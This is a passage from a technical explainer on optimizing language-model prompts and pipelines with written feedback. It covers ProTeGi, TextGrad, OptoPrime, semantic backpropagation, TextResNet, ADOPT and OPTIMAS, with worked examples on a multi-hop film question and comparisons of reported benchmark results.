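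Methods based on textual feedback have a language model do this reading. The optimizer model writes down what went wrong, then uses that criticism to rewrite the prompt. OPRO gained nothing when its prompt included failed questions, but its optimizer model had to write a new instruction directly from the examples, without first diagnosing the failures. Written criticism is more informative than a score but less reliable, because a score of 0 is right whenever the label is right, while a criticism is a guess about what caused the failure.

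### ProTeGi: criticize, edit, paraphrase, select

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, short for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), traces the idea of a textual gradient to this method. ProTeGi improves a single prompt in rounds:

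1. Run the prompt on 64 training examples and collect the errors.
2. Show the optimizer model the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. Each reason is a "gradient".
3. For each reason, show the optimizer model the prompt, the errors and the reason, and ask for an improved prompt.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each improved prompt.
5. Keep eight of the new prompts at random, estimate their scores, and carry the best four into the next round.

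If a prompt fails on 16 of the 64 examples and the optimizer uses every error, step 2 produces 16 criticisms, step 3 produces 16 edited prompts, and step 4 adds 32 paraphrases. ProTeGi keeps eight of these 48 prompts. From the second round on, it expands four prompts this way and selects four of the resulting 32 candidates. Carrying several candidates forward is called beam search. ProTeGi runs six rounds by default.

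Gradient descent moves against the gradient, and Pryzant and colleagues keep this convention. Their "gradient" describes a flaw, and the edit is supposed to remove it.

Scoring 32 candidates on all the data would be expensive, so ProTeGi treats the selection as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines in few pulls. Here each prompt is a machine, and a pull scores it on a few random examples. Under one common rule, UCB, the next pull goes to the prompt with the highest value of

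$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}},$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples behind that average, $t$ is the number of pulls so far, and $c$ is 2. Suppose that after 50 pulls of one example each, prompt A has averaged 0.80 over 40 examples and prompt B 0.70 over 10. Prompt A gets $0.80 + 0.63 = 1.43$ and prompt B gets $0.70 + 1.25 = 1.95$, so B goes next. Its score is lower, but much less certain.

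Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks, which were detecting hate speech, false statements, sarcasm in Arabic, and jailbreaks (messages meant to get an AI system to break its rules). They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are flagged correctly) and recall (the share of messages that should be flagged and are). With 50 evaluations per prompt, UCB reached 0.85 on jailbreak detection, compared with 0.77 when evaluations were divided equally among candidates. Beam search scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than following a single prompt on the three tasks compared.

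On average, ProTeGi improved on the original prompts by 15.3% and on APE-style rewording, which uses no criticism, by 3.9%. Both figures use the best test score among the final candidates, so they include some of the selection luck described above. More reassuringly, in a separate comparison with 12 trials per method and a very small budget, ProTeGi's accuracy was 5 points higher than rewording's on jailbreak detection and 1 or 2 points higher on the other tasks. Test scores peaked after about three rounds.

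The criticisms were uneven. On the task about false statements, the optimizer model criticized the prompt for ignoring the speaker's possible biases. The edited prompt took them into account, but it also changed "a lie (Yes) or not (No)" to "true (Yes) or false (No)", which reversed the labels. In jailbreak detection, the target model missed a message that asked for child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The optimizer model criticized the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks, and its new prompt was for detecting messages related to grooming, which is a different task. ProTeGi relies on its selection step to discard prompts like these.

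### TextGrad: passing criticism backwards

ProTeGi generates criticism of only one prompt, so it cannot trace a wrong final answer back to a prompt several steps earlier. TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, traces such errors by working backwards through the run. A language model criticizes the final output, then uses that criticism to criticize whatever produced the output, and so on back to the prompts.

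To do this, TextGrad needs a record of what came from what, called a computation graph. Every piece of text in the run is a variable $v$, computed from earlier variables, its predecessors, by some function:

$$v = f_v(\text{predecessors of } v).$$

The function can be a language-model call, a simulator or other code. The developer marks the variables that may change and gives each a short role description, such as "system prompt to the language model". The optimizer model tends to reduce a variable to a number if its role is "the final numerical answer", but writes out the reasoning if the role mentions it.

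The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is also text. It can come from a language model's evaluation of the output, from unit tests, or from a simulation.

Now suppose that a language-model call turned $x$ into $y$, and that TextGrad already has a criticism of $y$. The criticism of $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\!\left(x,\; y,\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\right).$$

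The fractions are notation borrowed from calculus, and each one stands for a passage of text. The operator $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ is another language-model call, in which the optimizer model receives $x$, $y$ and the criticism of $y$, and describes how to change $x$ to address that criticism. The prompt is the same for every application and includes an instruction not to propose a new version of $x$, which is done in a later step.

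A variable may have several successors, meaning variables computed from it. TextGrad then collects one criticism from each:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w\, \in\, \text{successors of } v} \nabla_{f}\!\left(v,\; w,\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right).$$

Finally, Textual Gradient Descent (TGD) updates the variable with one more call, which shows the optimizer model the current text and all the collected feedback and asks for an improved version:

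$$v \leftarrow \text{TGD}(v,\, F_v),$$

where $F_v$ is the set of criticisms from the previous equation.

Each part corresponds to a step in ordinary backpropagation:

| Backpropagation | TextGrad |
|---|---|
| A weight or intermediate value, which is a number | A variable, which is text with a role description |
| A loss such as $(y-t)^2$ | A written evaluation, test result or simulator output |
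| Multiply the gradient at $y$ by $\partial y/\partial x$ | Ask how to improve $x$, given the criticism of $y$ |
| Add the gradients from all successors | Collect the criticisms from all successors |
| Subtract the gradient times a step size | Ask for a rewritten variable |

### What the analogy leaves out

The update has no step size. Pryzant and colleagues note that ProTeGi leaves the size of each edit to the language model, and TGD does the same. A step size would be hard to define because text has no natural measure of distance. Adding the single word "not" reverses an instruction, while rewording the whole instruction may leave its meaning unchanged.

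A criticism also has no direction in the mathematical sense. In the two-layer network, we could use the gradient to predict almost exactly how much a small change in $w_1$ would lower the loss. We can't predict the effect of the comment "name the director in the query" this way, so we have to run the pipeline to check it. Opposing comments also don't cancel the way gradients of $+0.2$ and $-0.2$ do. If one comment is "be brief" and another is "explain every step", the optimizer model receives both and has to choose between them or find a way to satisfy both.

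Most importantly, written feedback lacks a gradient's guarantee that a small enough step will lower the loss when the loss is smooth and the gradient is nonzero. Lee, Boen and Finn show that rewriting from feedback could converge quickly even in a very large search space, but only under idealized assumptions. They offer the result as motivation, since real feedback is approximate and sometimes contradictory. When optimizing prompts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead score each new prompt on a validation set and keep it only if the score improves. They call gradients "a metaphor" for feedback, and *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) criticizes that metaphor.

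### One iteration on the film question

The failed run about *The Salt Lantern* has everything TextGrad needs except a way to pass feedback from the retrieved passages back to the query. The 2024 paper lists retrieval among the components its developers hoped to add, so the developer of the film pipeline has to write that operator. It can follow the same pattern by showing the optimizer model the query, the passages it returned and the criticism of those passages, then asking how to improve the query.

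Unlike backpropagation, written feedback can reach the steps before the retriever, because the optimizer model can roughly predict how search engines respond to different queries. Those predictions may be wrong for a particular engine.

The texts below are invented, but the order of the steps is TextGrad's:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Loss | "'Leeds' is wrong. The correct answer is 'Coimbra'." |
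| Feedback on the answer | "The answer should be the birthplace of Ines Valdoro, the director according to passage A. Leeds is Peter Hallam's birthplace." |
| Feedback on module 2's instruction | "Add a check that the birthplace belongs to the person in the question." |
| Feedback on the passages | "None of them gives Valdoro's birthplace. Passage B is about another director." |
| Feedback on the second query | "The query repeats the question, so the search matched 'director' and 'born'. It should name Ines Valdoro." |
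| Feedback on module 1's instruction | "The instruction doesn't mention using names from earlier passages." |

Module 1 ran twice, so its instruction has two successors, the first query and the second. The first query was fine and needs no criticism, but the record of that call is still useful. It shows the optimizer model that module 1 sometimes has no passages to work with. Without it, the obvious edit would be "search for the director's name", which would break the first search. With both records, the optimizer model might write:

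"Given the passages and the question, write a search query. If a passage names the person the question is about, search for that name and the missing fact. If there are no passages, search for the work named in the question."

With this instruction, module 1 should write something like "Ines Valdoro birthplace" at the second search, which retrieves the passage about Coimbra. The developer would score the new prompts on the validation set before keeping them, because fixing one run is weak evidence that they will work on other questions.

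The iteration takes up to 11 calls, compared with three for the run it is based on. TextGrad makes at most one feedback call for each of the eight connections in this graph that don't lead to the question or the label. It takes one more call to write the loss and two to rewrite the instructions.

The example also went unusually well. Each comment depends on the one before it, so a mistaken comment near the end of the pipeline misdirects the comments on all earlier steps, and longer pipelines give this more chances to happen. If the feedback on the answer had been "reply 'unknown' when unsure", nothing would have led the optimizer model to the second query. The loss also contains the word "Coimbra", which a careless rewrite could copy into the instruction.

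An example in the TextGrad paper shows that feedback can drift to a goal unrelated to the task. The target model had correctly counted eight animals, and a simple text comparison checked its answer. The feedback recommended a shorter response to make that comparison run faster, and the next call requested improvements to the system prompt that would serve this aim.

### Batches, constraints and momentum

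A prompt rewritten after one failure may fit only that failure, so TextGrad can also work in batches. It runs several questions and joins the feedback from each end to end. The joined text grows with the batch, whereas averaging numerical gradients gives a result of the same size for any batch. A batch of three film questions would produce up to six comments on module 1's instruction, two for each question. The optimizer model's prompt includes a warning that feedback may be noisy, and the model has to work out which parts matter.

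Constraints are sentences added to the optimizer model's prompt, such as a requirement that the last line of a solution give the answer in a fixed format. Nothing forces the model to follow them, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues observe that language models follow simple constraints but become less reliable when there are many.

In numerical training, momentum adds a fraction of earlier gradients to the current one: $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $\beta$ is a number below 1. This smooths out noise and speeds up movement in a consistent direction. TextGrad implements momentum by showing the optimizer model earlier versions of the variable. This resembles OPRO's history without the scores, and it has no $\beta$ to control how much weight earlier versions get.

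Other methods keep a history of the feedback itself. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) adds past textual gradients to ProTeGi. Feedback Descent shows the optimizer model the best version so far and the comments on every earlier attempt. A comment on a rejected attempt can then keep the model from trying the same thing again.

### Improving a prompt or improving one answer

TextGrad can use the same equations to improve either a prompt that will serve many questions or the solution to a single question. An improved prompt has to work on questions the optimizer has never seen, but the optimization runs only once. Improving solutions requires a new optimization for every question, though each result only has to be right for its own question. Prompts can be optimized on labeled training data, but no labels are available when a user is waiting for an answer, so a language model or a set of tests has to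 supply the criticism.

Solution optimization is where TextGrad's best-known results come from. All of them date from 2024 and use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year:

| Task | Single attempt | With TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| MMLU machine learning | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| MMLU college physics | 91.2% | 95.1% |
| LeetCode-Hard (programming) | 23% | 36% |

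On GPQA, the model criticized and revised its solution three times, and a majority vote over all the versions decided the final answer. Each revision took three calls, one each for the loss, the feedback and the update, so TextGrad used about ten calls per question where the baseline used one. The paper doesn't compare TextGrad with a vote among independent attempts, which could also have raised the score, so the gain may not come from the criticism. The gain is also small, about eight of the 198 questions.

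The programming result is better supported because the feedback included the results of running the code on a few tests. The final code then had to pass LeetCode's hidden tests. The closest competitor was Reflexion, in which a model reflects in writing on failed tests and tries again. It solved 31% of the problems with the same maximum of five rounds and, unlike TextGrad, had a worked example in its prompt. But TextGrad's lead of 5 points, averaged over five runs, amounts to only about two of the 39 problems.

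Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used TextGrad to revise molecules, with feedback based on simulated binding to proteins, and to adjust the settings of a radiotherapy planning program. In both cases, outside software evaluated each solution.

For prompts, they used GPT-4o to improve instructions for the cheaper GPT-3.5. The comparison is with DSPy's random search over bootstrapped demonstrations, using eight demonstrations per prompt:

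| Task | Starting prompt | DSPy demonstrations | TextGrad instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Word sorting | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

In one object-counting run, GPT-3.5 counted "three yams" as a single vegetable and gave a total of 7 instead of 9. The feedback suggested stating each quantity explicitly, and the final prompt has the model list every item with its quantity before adding them up. On GSM8K, combining TextGrad's instruction with DSPy's demonstrations reached 82.1%, so the gains from the two methods mostly overlapped.

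Each run used only 36 training examples, in 12 batches of three. Checking every new prompt on the 100 validation questions for object counting took up to 1,200 more rollouts, so most of the computation went into testing the prompts. All three tasks use a single language-model call, so the results show that criticism can improve a prompt but are not evidence that it remains useful when passed back through a pipeline of several calls.

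A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025).

### Tuning the optimizer's own prompts

TextGrad's optimizer model also has a prompt, which people wrote by hand and kept general so that it would suit code and molecules as well as prompts. *metaTextGrad* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) optimizes this prompt for each task. A stronger model reads the current prompt and an example question, then proposes a more specific version. The optimizer uses the new prompt to improve a program, and metaTextGrad keeps the prompt if that program scores better on the validation set. In a second stage, the stronger model writes code that combines several optimizers.

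Over four benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as the target model, metaTextGrad raised average test accuracy from 41% without optimization to 53%. Plain TGD reached 43%, and MIPROv2, the best of the existing methods, reached 47%. Most of metaTextGrad's lead comes from one task, completing sequences of brackets, where it scored 37% and no other method scored more than 26%. The winning program for that task had seven modules, including one that simulated a stack of open brackets, so much of the gain came from changing the pipeline's structure. But rewriting TGD's own prompt also raised TGD's score on the task, from 10% to 24%.

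The approach needs a strong top-level model. In 2025, it worked with OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not adequately with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tuned optimizer also transferred only partly. On the bracket task with Claude 3 Haiku, it scored 35%, compared with 34% for an untuned optimizer that already searched over structures.

### Checking the feedback

Situmorang, Krisnadhi and Wibisono (2025), in *TextualVerifier*, try to catch bad feedback before it does damage. Their verifier splits a text into steps, writes alternative versions of each step, chooses among them by majority vote and joins the winners back together. They added it to TextGrad's solution optimization with Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 412 questions from GPQA and the two MMLU subjects:

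| What the verifier checks | Accuracy | Extra calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2% | 0 |
| The loss | 70.4% | 5.9 |
| The revised solution | 65.0% | 9.6 |
| Both | 67.2% | 15.1 |

Checking the textual loss increased the number of correct answers by about nine, but checking the revised solution reduced it by about 13. The drop was concentrated in machine learning, where accuracy fell by 18.8 points. A likely reason is that the verifier also corrects what it checks. A flawed correction to the textual loss still has to go through the optimizer model before it affects the solution, whereas a flawed correction to the finished solution can directly replace a right answer with a wrong one.

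A simpler precaution is to choose which examples receive feedback. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from a prompt with 74.1% accuracy and rewrote it once. Feedback on a failed case raised accuracy to 88.9%, while feedback on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. A model that has to criticize a good answer will find something to change, as it did with the eight animals. This example is extreme, however. In a fuller test on three benchmarks, learning only from correct answers changed accuracy by less than 2 points, while learning only from failures, combined with STEVE's other safeguard, raised it by 4.5 to 17.8 points. *Introducing MAPO* takes the opposite approach, generating "positive gradients" from correct examples.

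That other safeguard deals with prompts that become too specialized. After 12 rewrites based on failures alone, the prompt in the first example had grown to more than 1,000 tokens, and its accuracy had fallen back to 73.2%. STEVE therefore tests each new prompt on 4 hard cases and on 20 questions that the original prompt answered correctly. It accepts the new prompt only if

$$\text{improvement on hard cases} - \lambda_t \cdot \text{loss on the others} > 0, \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t,$$

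where $t$ is the number of the current step, starting from 0. Suppose a rewrite fixes one of the 4 hard cases and breaks 2 of the 20 others. At the first step, the result is $0.25 - 1.5 \times 0.10 = 0.10$, and STEVE accepts the rewrite. At the twelfth, it is $0.25 - 2.6 \times 0.10 = -0.01$, and STEVE rejects it. Removing this test lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.5 points on the three benchmarks.

Xu, Li and colleagues also repeated the older methods on newer models, with gpt-5.4-mini as the target and gpt-5.4 as the optimizer model:

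| Task | Starting prompt | ProTeGi | TextGrad | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting, harder version | 18.0 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Geometric shapes, harder version | 24.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 27.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.5 |

Written feedback still helps these models on tasks they often fail, but they already answer almost every grade-school maths question correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. The ranking of the three methods is less certain. The scores on the two harder tasks are all even numbers, which is consistent with test sets of 50 questions. On sets that small, a lead of 8 or 10 points could be chance. On the 800 problems of DS-1000, the three methods score within half a point of one another.

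## Finding which component caused a failure

In the failed run about *The Salt Lantern*, module 2 gave the wrong answer because module 1 left the director's name out of its second query. Credit assignment is the problem of tracing a result back to the component responsible.

A developer could investigate by replacing one component's output and rerunning the rest of the pipeline. With "Ines Valdoro birthplace" as the second query, the search finds the passage about Coimbra and the score rises to 1. But the developer first has to think of the better query. The test can also point to the wrong component. Replacing module 2's output, "Leeds", with "Coimbra" raises the score too, but module 2 had no passage that mentioned Coimbra, so it could only have guessed. A fair method has to account for what each component could have done with its input.

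### Feedback that explodes or vanishes

To find which component caused a failure, TextGrad passes criticism back from one component to the next. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* that this method breaks down in long pipelines.

If the feedback at each step repeats everything from the later steps and adds more, the messages grow. Let $B(g)$ be the number of tokens in a piece of feedback $g$ that has passed back through $k$ components, and let $S(g)$, between 0 and 1, measure how specific and usable it is. The textual gradient explodes if keeping $S(g)$ above a fixed level requires

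$$\mathbb{E}[B(g)] \ge c\,\gamma^k, \qquad \gamma > 1,\; c > 0.$$

Summarizing the feedback keeps it short but loses detail. The textual gradient vanishes if

$$\mathbb{E}[S(g)] \le C\,\alpha^k, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,\; C > 0.$$

If each step keeps 80% of the useful detail, 41% is left after four steps and 1% after 20. In the film pipeline, "name Ines Valdoro in the second query" might become "write more specific queries" and then "improve retrieval", which doesn't help rewrite module 1's instruction.

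Chen and colleagues derive both formulas by assuming that every rewording loses a fixed fraction of the information. That need not be true. If each step only added a comment of fixed length, for example, message length would grow linearly with the number of steps.

In one experiment, researchers extended a four-module pipeline for BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, to 20 modules by adding steps that reformat the code, expand its documentation or check its style. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000, or roughly 19% per added module. When summaries kept the feedback short, the share of modules that improved after receiving it fell from 36% to 5%. On counting problems with containers nested inside one another, accuracy with summarized feedback fell from 84% at one level of nesting to 28% at five.

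The longest messages, at 32,000 tokens, fill only a quarter of the 128,000-token limit the paper gives as an example, though it describes them as overflowing the model's context. The more immediate danger is that the optimizer model overlooks one useful sentence in a very long message. The stretched pipeline is also artificial, since the added steps don't affect whether the code works, so feedback in a real 20-module pipeline might degrade faster or more slowly.

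### Criticizing each module separately

Textual Equilibrium Propagation, the remedy Chen and colleagues propose, gives each module its own critic instead of passing feedback between modules. The critic is a language model that scores the module's output for qualities such as clarity, completeness and use of the available context. In the free phase, the method revises each module until its scores settle or 20 rounds have passed. In the nudged phase, it makes small edits to each prompt that are meant to serve the whole task, and reruns the pipeline. An optimizer model then combines the feedback from both phases into a new prompt. The method keeps an edit only if the validation score doesn't fall.

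With this method, the share of modules that improved fell only from 37% to 33% in the stretched pipeline. A local critic could also catch the fault in the film run, because a query that repeats the question doesn't use passage A. It would be less likely to catch a query that looks sensible but works badly with this search engine.

However, a pipeline can give a poor final answer even when each component does its own job well. On HotPotQA, the full method reached an F1 score of 48.7, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The score was 36.8 without the free phase and 22.3 without the nudged phase. The unoptimized pipeline scored 33.9, and it is hard to explain why removing the nudged phase gave a result so far below that, because the validation check should have rejected such damaging edits.

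### The whole trace in one call

Trace, a Python library, also avoids step-by-step feedback. It records the operations in a program as they run, then extracts the part of the record that connects the adjustable parameters to the feedback. Its optimizer, OptoPrime, writes this part as a short program-like text and puts it in a single prompt with the feedback and earlier attempts. The optimizer model returns new parameter values, which can include code and numerical settings as well as prompts. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (2024) compares these execution records to the gradients in backpropagation.

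*Trace is the next AutoDiff*, a set of slides by Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan for a talk on the library, illustrates the idea with a program that chooses a mouse button. The feedback is "Left click on the icon", but the computer swaps the two buttons. A model given only the choice and the feedback would pick the left button, but if it is also told about the swap, it can work out that the program should choose the right button. When Cheng and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated robot arm, OptoPrime did better with the execution record than without it.

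For the film question, one prompt would contain a record of both instructions, both queries, the passages and the answer. From this, the optimizer model could detect that passage A named Valdoro and that the next query did not use the name. Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-Based Agentic Systems*, see two drawbacks. The record contains no advice on how to improve each part, so the model has to find the fault and the remedy in one step. It also grows in proportion to the depth of the pipeline.

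### What else the component received

Semantic backpropagation, introduced by Wang and colleagues, keeps TextGrad's step-by-step feedback but gives the optimizer model all of a component's inputs at each step. When TextGrad generates feedback on module 2's instruction, for example, its formula leaves out the passages that module 2 read. Without the passages, the optimizer model can't determine that module 2 had no way to reach the right answer, so it might suggest "check your facts" or even "answer 'Coimbra'".

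Producing feedback on a prompt takes no extra model call. Ordinary code combines the component's other inputs, its output and the criticism of that output, and the optimizer model reads the combined text when it rewrites the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a pipeline with three prompts. GPT-4o-mini ran the pipeline and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the feedback. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the two parts of BIG-Bench Hard listed separately:

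| Benchmark | Semantic backpropagation | TextGrad | OptoPrime, rerun by Wang and colleagues | OptoPrime, as its developers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 | 78.2 | 83.9 | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard, language | 82.5 | 48.7 | 42.3 | 75.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, algorithms | 85.6 | 66.9 | 50.4 | 80.6 |
| BigCodeBench | 27.8 | 27.6 | – | – |

Two problems weaken the large gaps as evidence of better blame assignment. Wang and colleagues scored about 30 points below OptoPrime's reported results when they tried to reproduce them, so their TextGrad scores may be too low as well. The starting prompts also left out the answer format, such as whether to write "True" or "1", so a method that learned the format quickly would have gained many points without assigning blame any better.

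The ablation changes one part of the method at a time on the task of judging whether a political statement is a lie. Five components each examine one aspect, such as the speaker's party, and a sixth decides. The full method scored 71.2%, and a version that ignored the components' other inputs scored 63.2%. With standard errors of 3.2 and 4.1 points, that gap could be chance. Removing the feedback gave 66.0%. Removing the check that new prompts do better on validation examples gave 49.2%, the only clear drop.

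### Separating a component's own errors from inherited ones

Once the optimizer model can see what a component received, it can also judge whether the error was already there. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, built a method around that judgement. They describe three ways in which feedback goes astray:

- In signal blockage, the feedback is too vague by the time it reaches the component at fault, as with "improve retrieval" for module 1.
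- In downstream over-correction, a later component has to make up for an earlier error, as when module 2 gets the advice to answer "Coimbra" without any evidence.
- In upstream pollution, an earlier component changes because of a later one's mistake. If module 2 had misread a good passage, changing module 1's query would only do harm.

In TextResNet, each component adds its output to a shared record, which keeps the component's input separate from its contribution. The optimizer model works backwards through the components, writing a local message about each one's prompt and an upstream message for the components before it. If the fault is local, the optimizer replaces the upstream message with a stop marker. If the input was bad, it leaves the local message empty and the prompt doesn't change. In the film run, module 2's local message would be empty because "Leeds" was faithful to the passages.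 The blame would pass through the retriever to module 1 and stop there.

The method also uses the local messages to choose which prompt to rewrite. If component $k$ has received $\rho_k$ local messages since its last update, its chance of being next is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\rho_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours the component with the most messages. With six messages for module 1, two for module 2 and $\tau = 2$, module 1 has an 88% chance.

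To test the attribution, Huang and colleagues shuffled the first module's outputs between HotPotQA questions, so that the later modules worked from irrelevant queries. The feedback for the final module correctly attributed the failure to its input 96% of the time. This test could not detect a tendency to blame the input too often, because a critic that always blamed the input would score 100%. In a second check, which covered that error as well, four annotators read feedback from 50 optimization runs. They judged about 85% of TextResNet's messages to be specific and directed at the right module, compared with about 25% of TextGrad's.

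Better attribution explains only part of the improvement in scores. Huang and colleagues started from TextGrad and added one element at a time:

| Version | HotPotQA (F1) | BigCodeBench (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 35.7 |
| + shared record | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| + separate local and upstream messages | 36.7 | 36.5 |
| + stopping or redirecting the blame | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| + choosing which prompt to rewrite | 46.2 | 37.9 |

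Choosing which prompt to rewrite produced the largest gain on both benchmarks. That choice relies on the local messages, so it benefits from the attribution. The gain from the shared record is harder to interpret because changing how components pass on information may improve the pipeline even without better feedback.

### Dividing up one diagnosis

*ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) diagnoses the whole pipeline's failure and then divides the diagnosis among the modules. An optimizer model first reads the pipeline's code and some successful runs, and describes how each module's output affects the final answer. For each failed run, it lists the errors in the answer and explains why the pipeline made them. It then uses each module's description to find the part of the explanation that concerns that module, and writes the output the module should have produced. These corrected outputs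 serve as labels, so a developer can improve each module with any optimizer for single prompts.

One of their examples, a HotPotQA question about where the game *Angry Birds* first launched, closely resembles the film question. The label was "New Zealand", but the pipeline answered "iOS and Maemo devices" after two queries that mostly repeated the question. ADOPT attributed the error to searching for platforms instead of places, and the corrected query began "In which country". After many such cases, the new instruction for the query module required it to identify what the retrieved text was still missing, the skill that module 1 lacks.

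A corrected query is still a guess, because ADOPT uses it as a label without first running it to see what it retrieves. Bootstrapping instead takes its queries from runs that succeeded. ADOPT does test the resulting prompts by searching for the combination that scores best, much as MIPRO does.

ADOPT also uses Shapley values to estimate how much each module's new prompt contributes. A module's Shapley value is the average gain from adding its new prompt, over every order in which the new prompts could be added. Suppose the film pipeline scores 50% with the old prompts, 60% with only module 1's new prompt, 52% with only module 2's, and 66% with both. Module 1's value is the average of $60 - 50 = 10$ and $66 - 52 = 14$, or 12 points. Module 2's is the average of 2 and 6, or 4 points. In the next round, ADOPT would write more candidates for module 1. It estimates these values from combinations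 it has already scored, so it needs no extra runs.

Zhao and colleagues tested ADOPT on five pipelines with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, and it had the highest average score on all of them. These are accuracies in percent for two of the pipelines, averaged over three runs:

| Method | HotPotQA | HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 52 | 55 |
| TextGrad | – | 58 |
| OptoPrime | – | 59 |
| MIPRO | 62 | 62 |
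| GEPA | 63 | 65 |
| ADOPT, instructions only | 67 | 69 |
| ADOPT, instructions and demonstrations | 69 | 71 |
| ADOPT without the analysis of each module's influence | 64 | 67 |
| ADOPT without the search over combinations | 62 | 66 |

GEPA changes only instructions, so the fairest comparison is with the instructions-only version, which scores 4 points higher than GEPA on both tasks. The analysis of influence adds 4 or 5 points and the search over combinations adds 5 to 7, so testing the prompts matters at least as much as the diagnosis. Allocating effort by Shapley value barely changed accuracy, but without it the optimizer used 55% more tokens on HotPotQA.

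Zhao and colleagues ran TextGrad and OptoPrime on only two of the five pipelines because they consider both methods unsuited to loops. This reason isn't convincing, since any finished run of a loop is a sequence of calls, as in the film example, and Cheng and colleagues trained their robot controller on tasks of up to ten steps.

### Working back from the right answer

Target propagation also gives each component a corrected output, but derives it by working backwards from the label. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems*, look for an input that would have led the last component to the right answer. That input then becomes the target for the components before it. If a component $M$ with prompt $\pi$ received $I_0$ and should have produced $\hat{O}$, its ideal input is

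$$\hat{I} = \arg\min_{I}\; \ell\big(M(I;\pi),\,\hat{O}\big) + \lambda\,\ell(I,\, I_0),$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two texts and $\lambda$ sets how close the new input must stay to the old one. Nobody can solve this equation for text, so a language model proposes an answer.

In the film run, module 2 should have produced "Coimbra", so its ideal input would include the passage about Valdoro's birth. But the smallest input change that would produce that answer is to replace "Leeds" with "Coimbra" in the Hallam passage. The retriever's target would then be a false passage that no query could retrieve.

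Zhu and colleagues apply the method only to pipelines in which several modules work in parallel and one module combines their outputs. In other pipelines, a component that feeds several others could receive conflicting targets. Zhu and colleagues also allow fewer edits to each prompt as the optimization goes on. They prove that the prompts converge under simplified conditions, such as single-token inputs and outputs, although the final prompts could still be poor.

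### A learned reward for each component

OPTIMAS, by Wu and colleagues, automates the replacement test from the start of this section. It runs the pipeline up to one component, samples two different outputs from that component, and runs the remaining steps several times with each. It then marks the output with the higher average final score as preferred. For module 1's second query, "Ines Valdoro birthplace" might lead to the right answer in nine runs out of ten, and the repeated question in only two. This works without anyone writing the better query by hand, as long as the module sometimes produces it.

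OPTIMAS then trains a reward model to predict these preferences, so that it can judge new outputs without running the rest of the pipeline. If $r_k(x, y)$ is the reward for component $k$ when it produces $y$ from input $x$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_k(x, y^+) - r_k(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred output and $y^-$ the other. If both get the same reward, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred one gets 2 more, the loss is 0.13. All the components share one language model with eight billion weights, and each has a small output layer of its own.

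To improve a prompt, OPTIMAS generates a few alternatives, picks the one with the highest average reward, and keeps it if the whole pipeline does better on 20 validation examples. Changing one component can make the rewards for other components inaccurate. For instance, a query that suited the old module 2 may not suit the new one. OPTIMAS therefore keeps updating the reward model with fresh comparisons.

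Averaged over five pipelines, the learned rewards identified the better of two outputs 78% of the time. GPT-4o, with 20 examples in its prompt, did so 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. This is a reason for caution about any method that relies on a language model's judgment of intermediate steps. The comparison is not quite fair to those methods, though, because an optimizer model that reads a whole failed run and the correct answer has more information than a judge that scores one output.

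### What the feedback costs

The table estimates how many language-model calls each method would need to diagnose the failed film run and rewrite the prompts. The counts exclude validation and assume a fixed sentence supplies the correct answer, which removes one of the 11 calls counted earlier for TextGrad.

| Method | What it uses to change a component's prompt | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | Criticism passed back one step at a time | Up to 10 |
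| OptoPrime | The relevant part of the trace, read all at once | 1 |
| Semantic backpropagation | The component's other inputs, its output and criticism of that output | 6 |
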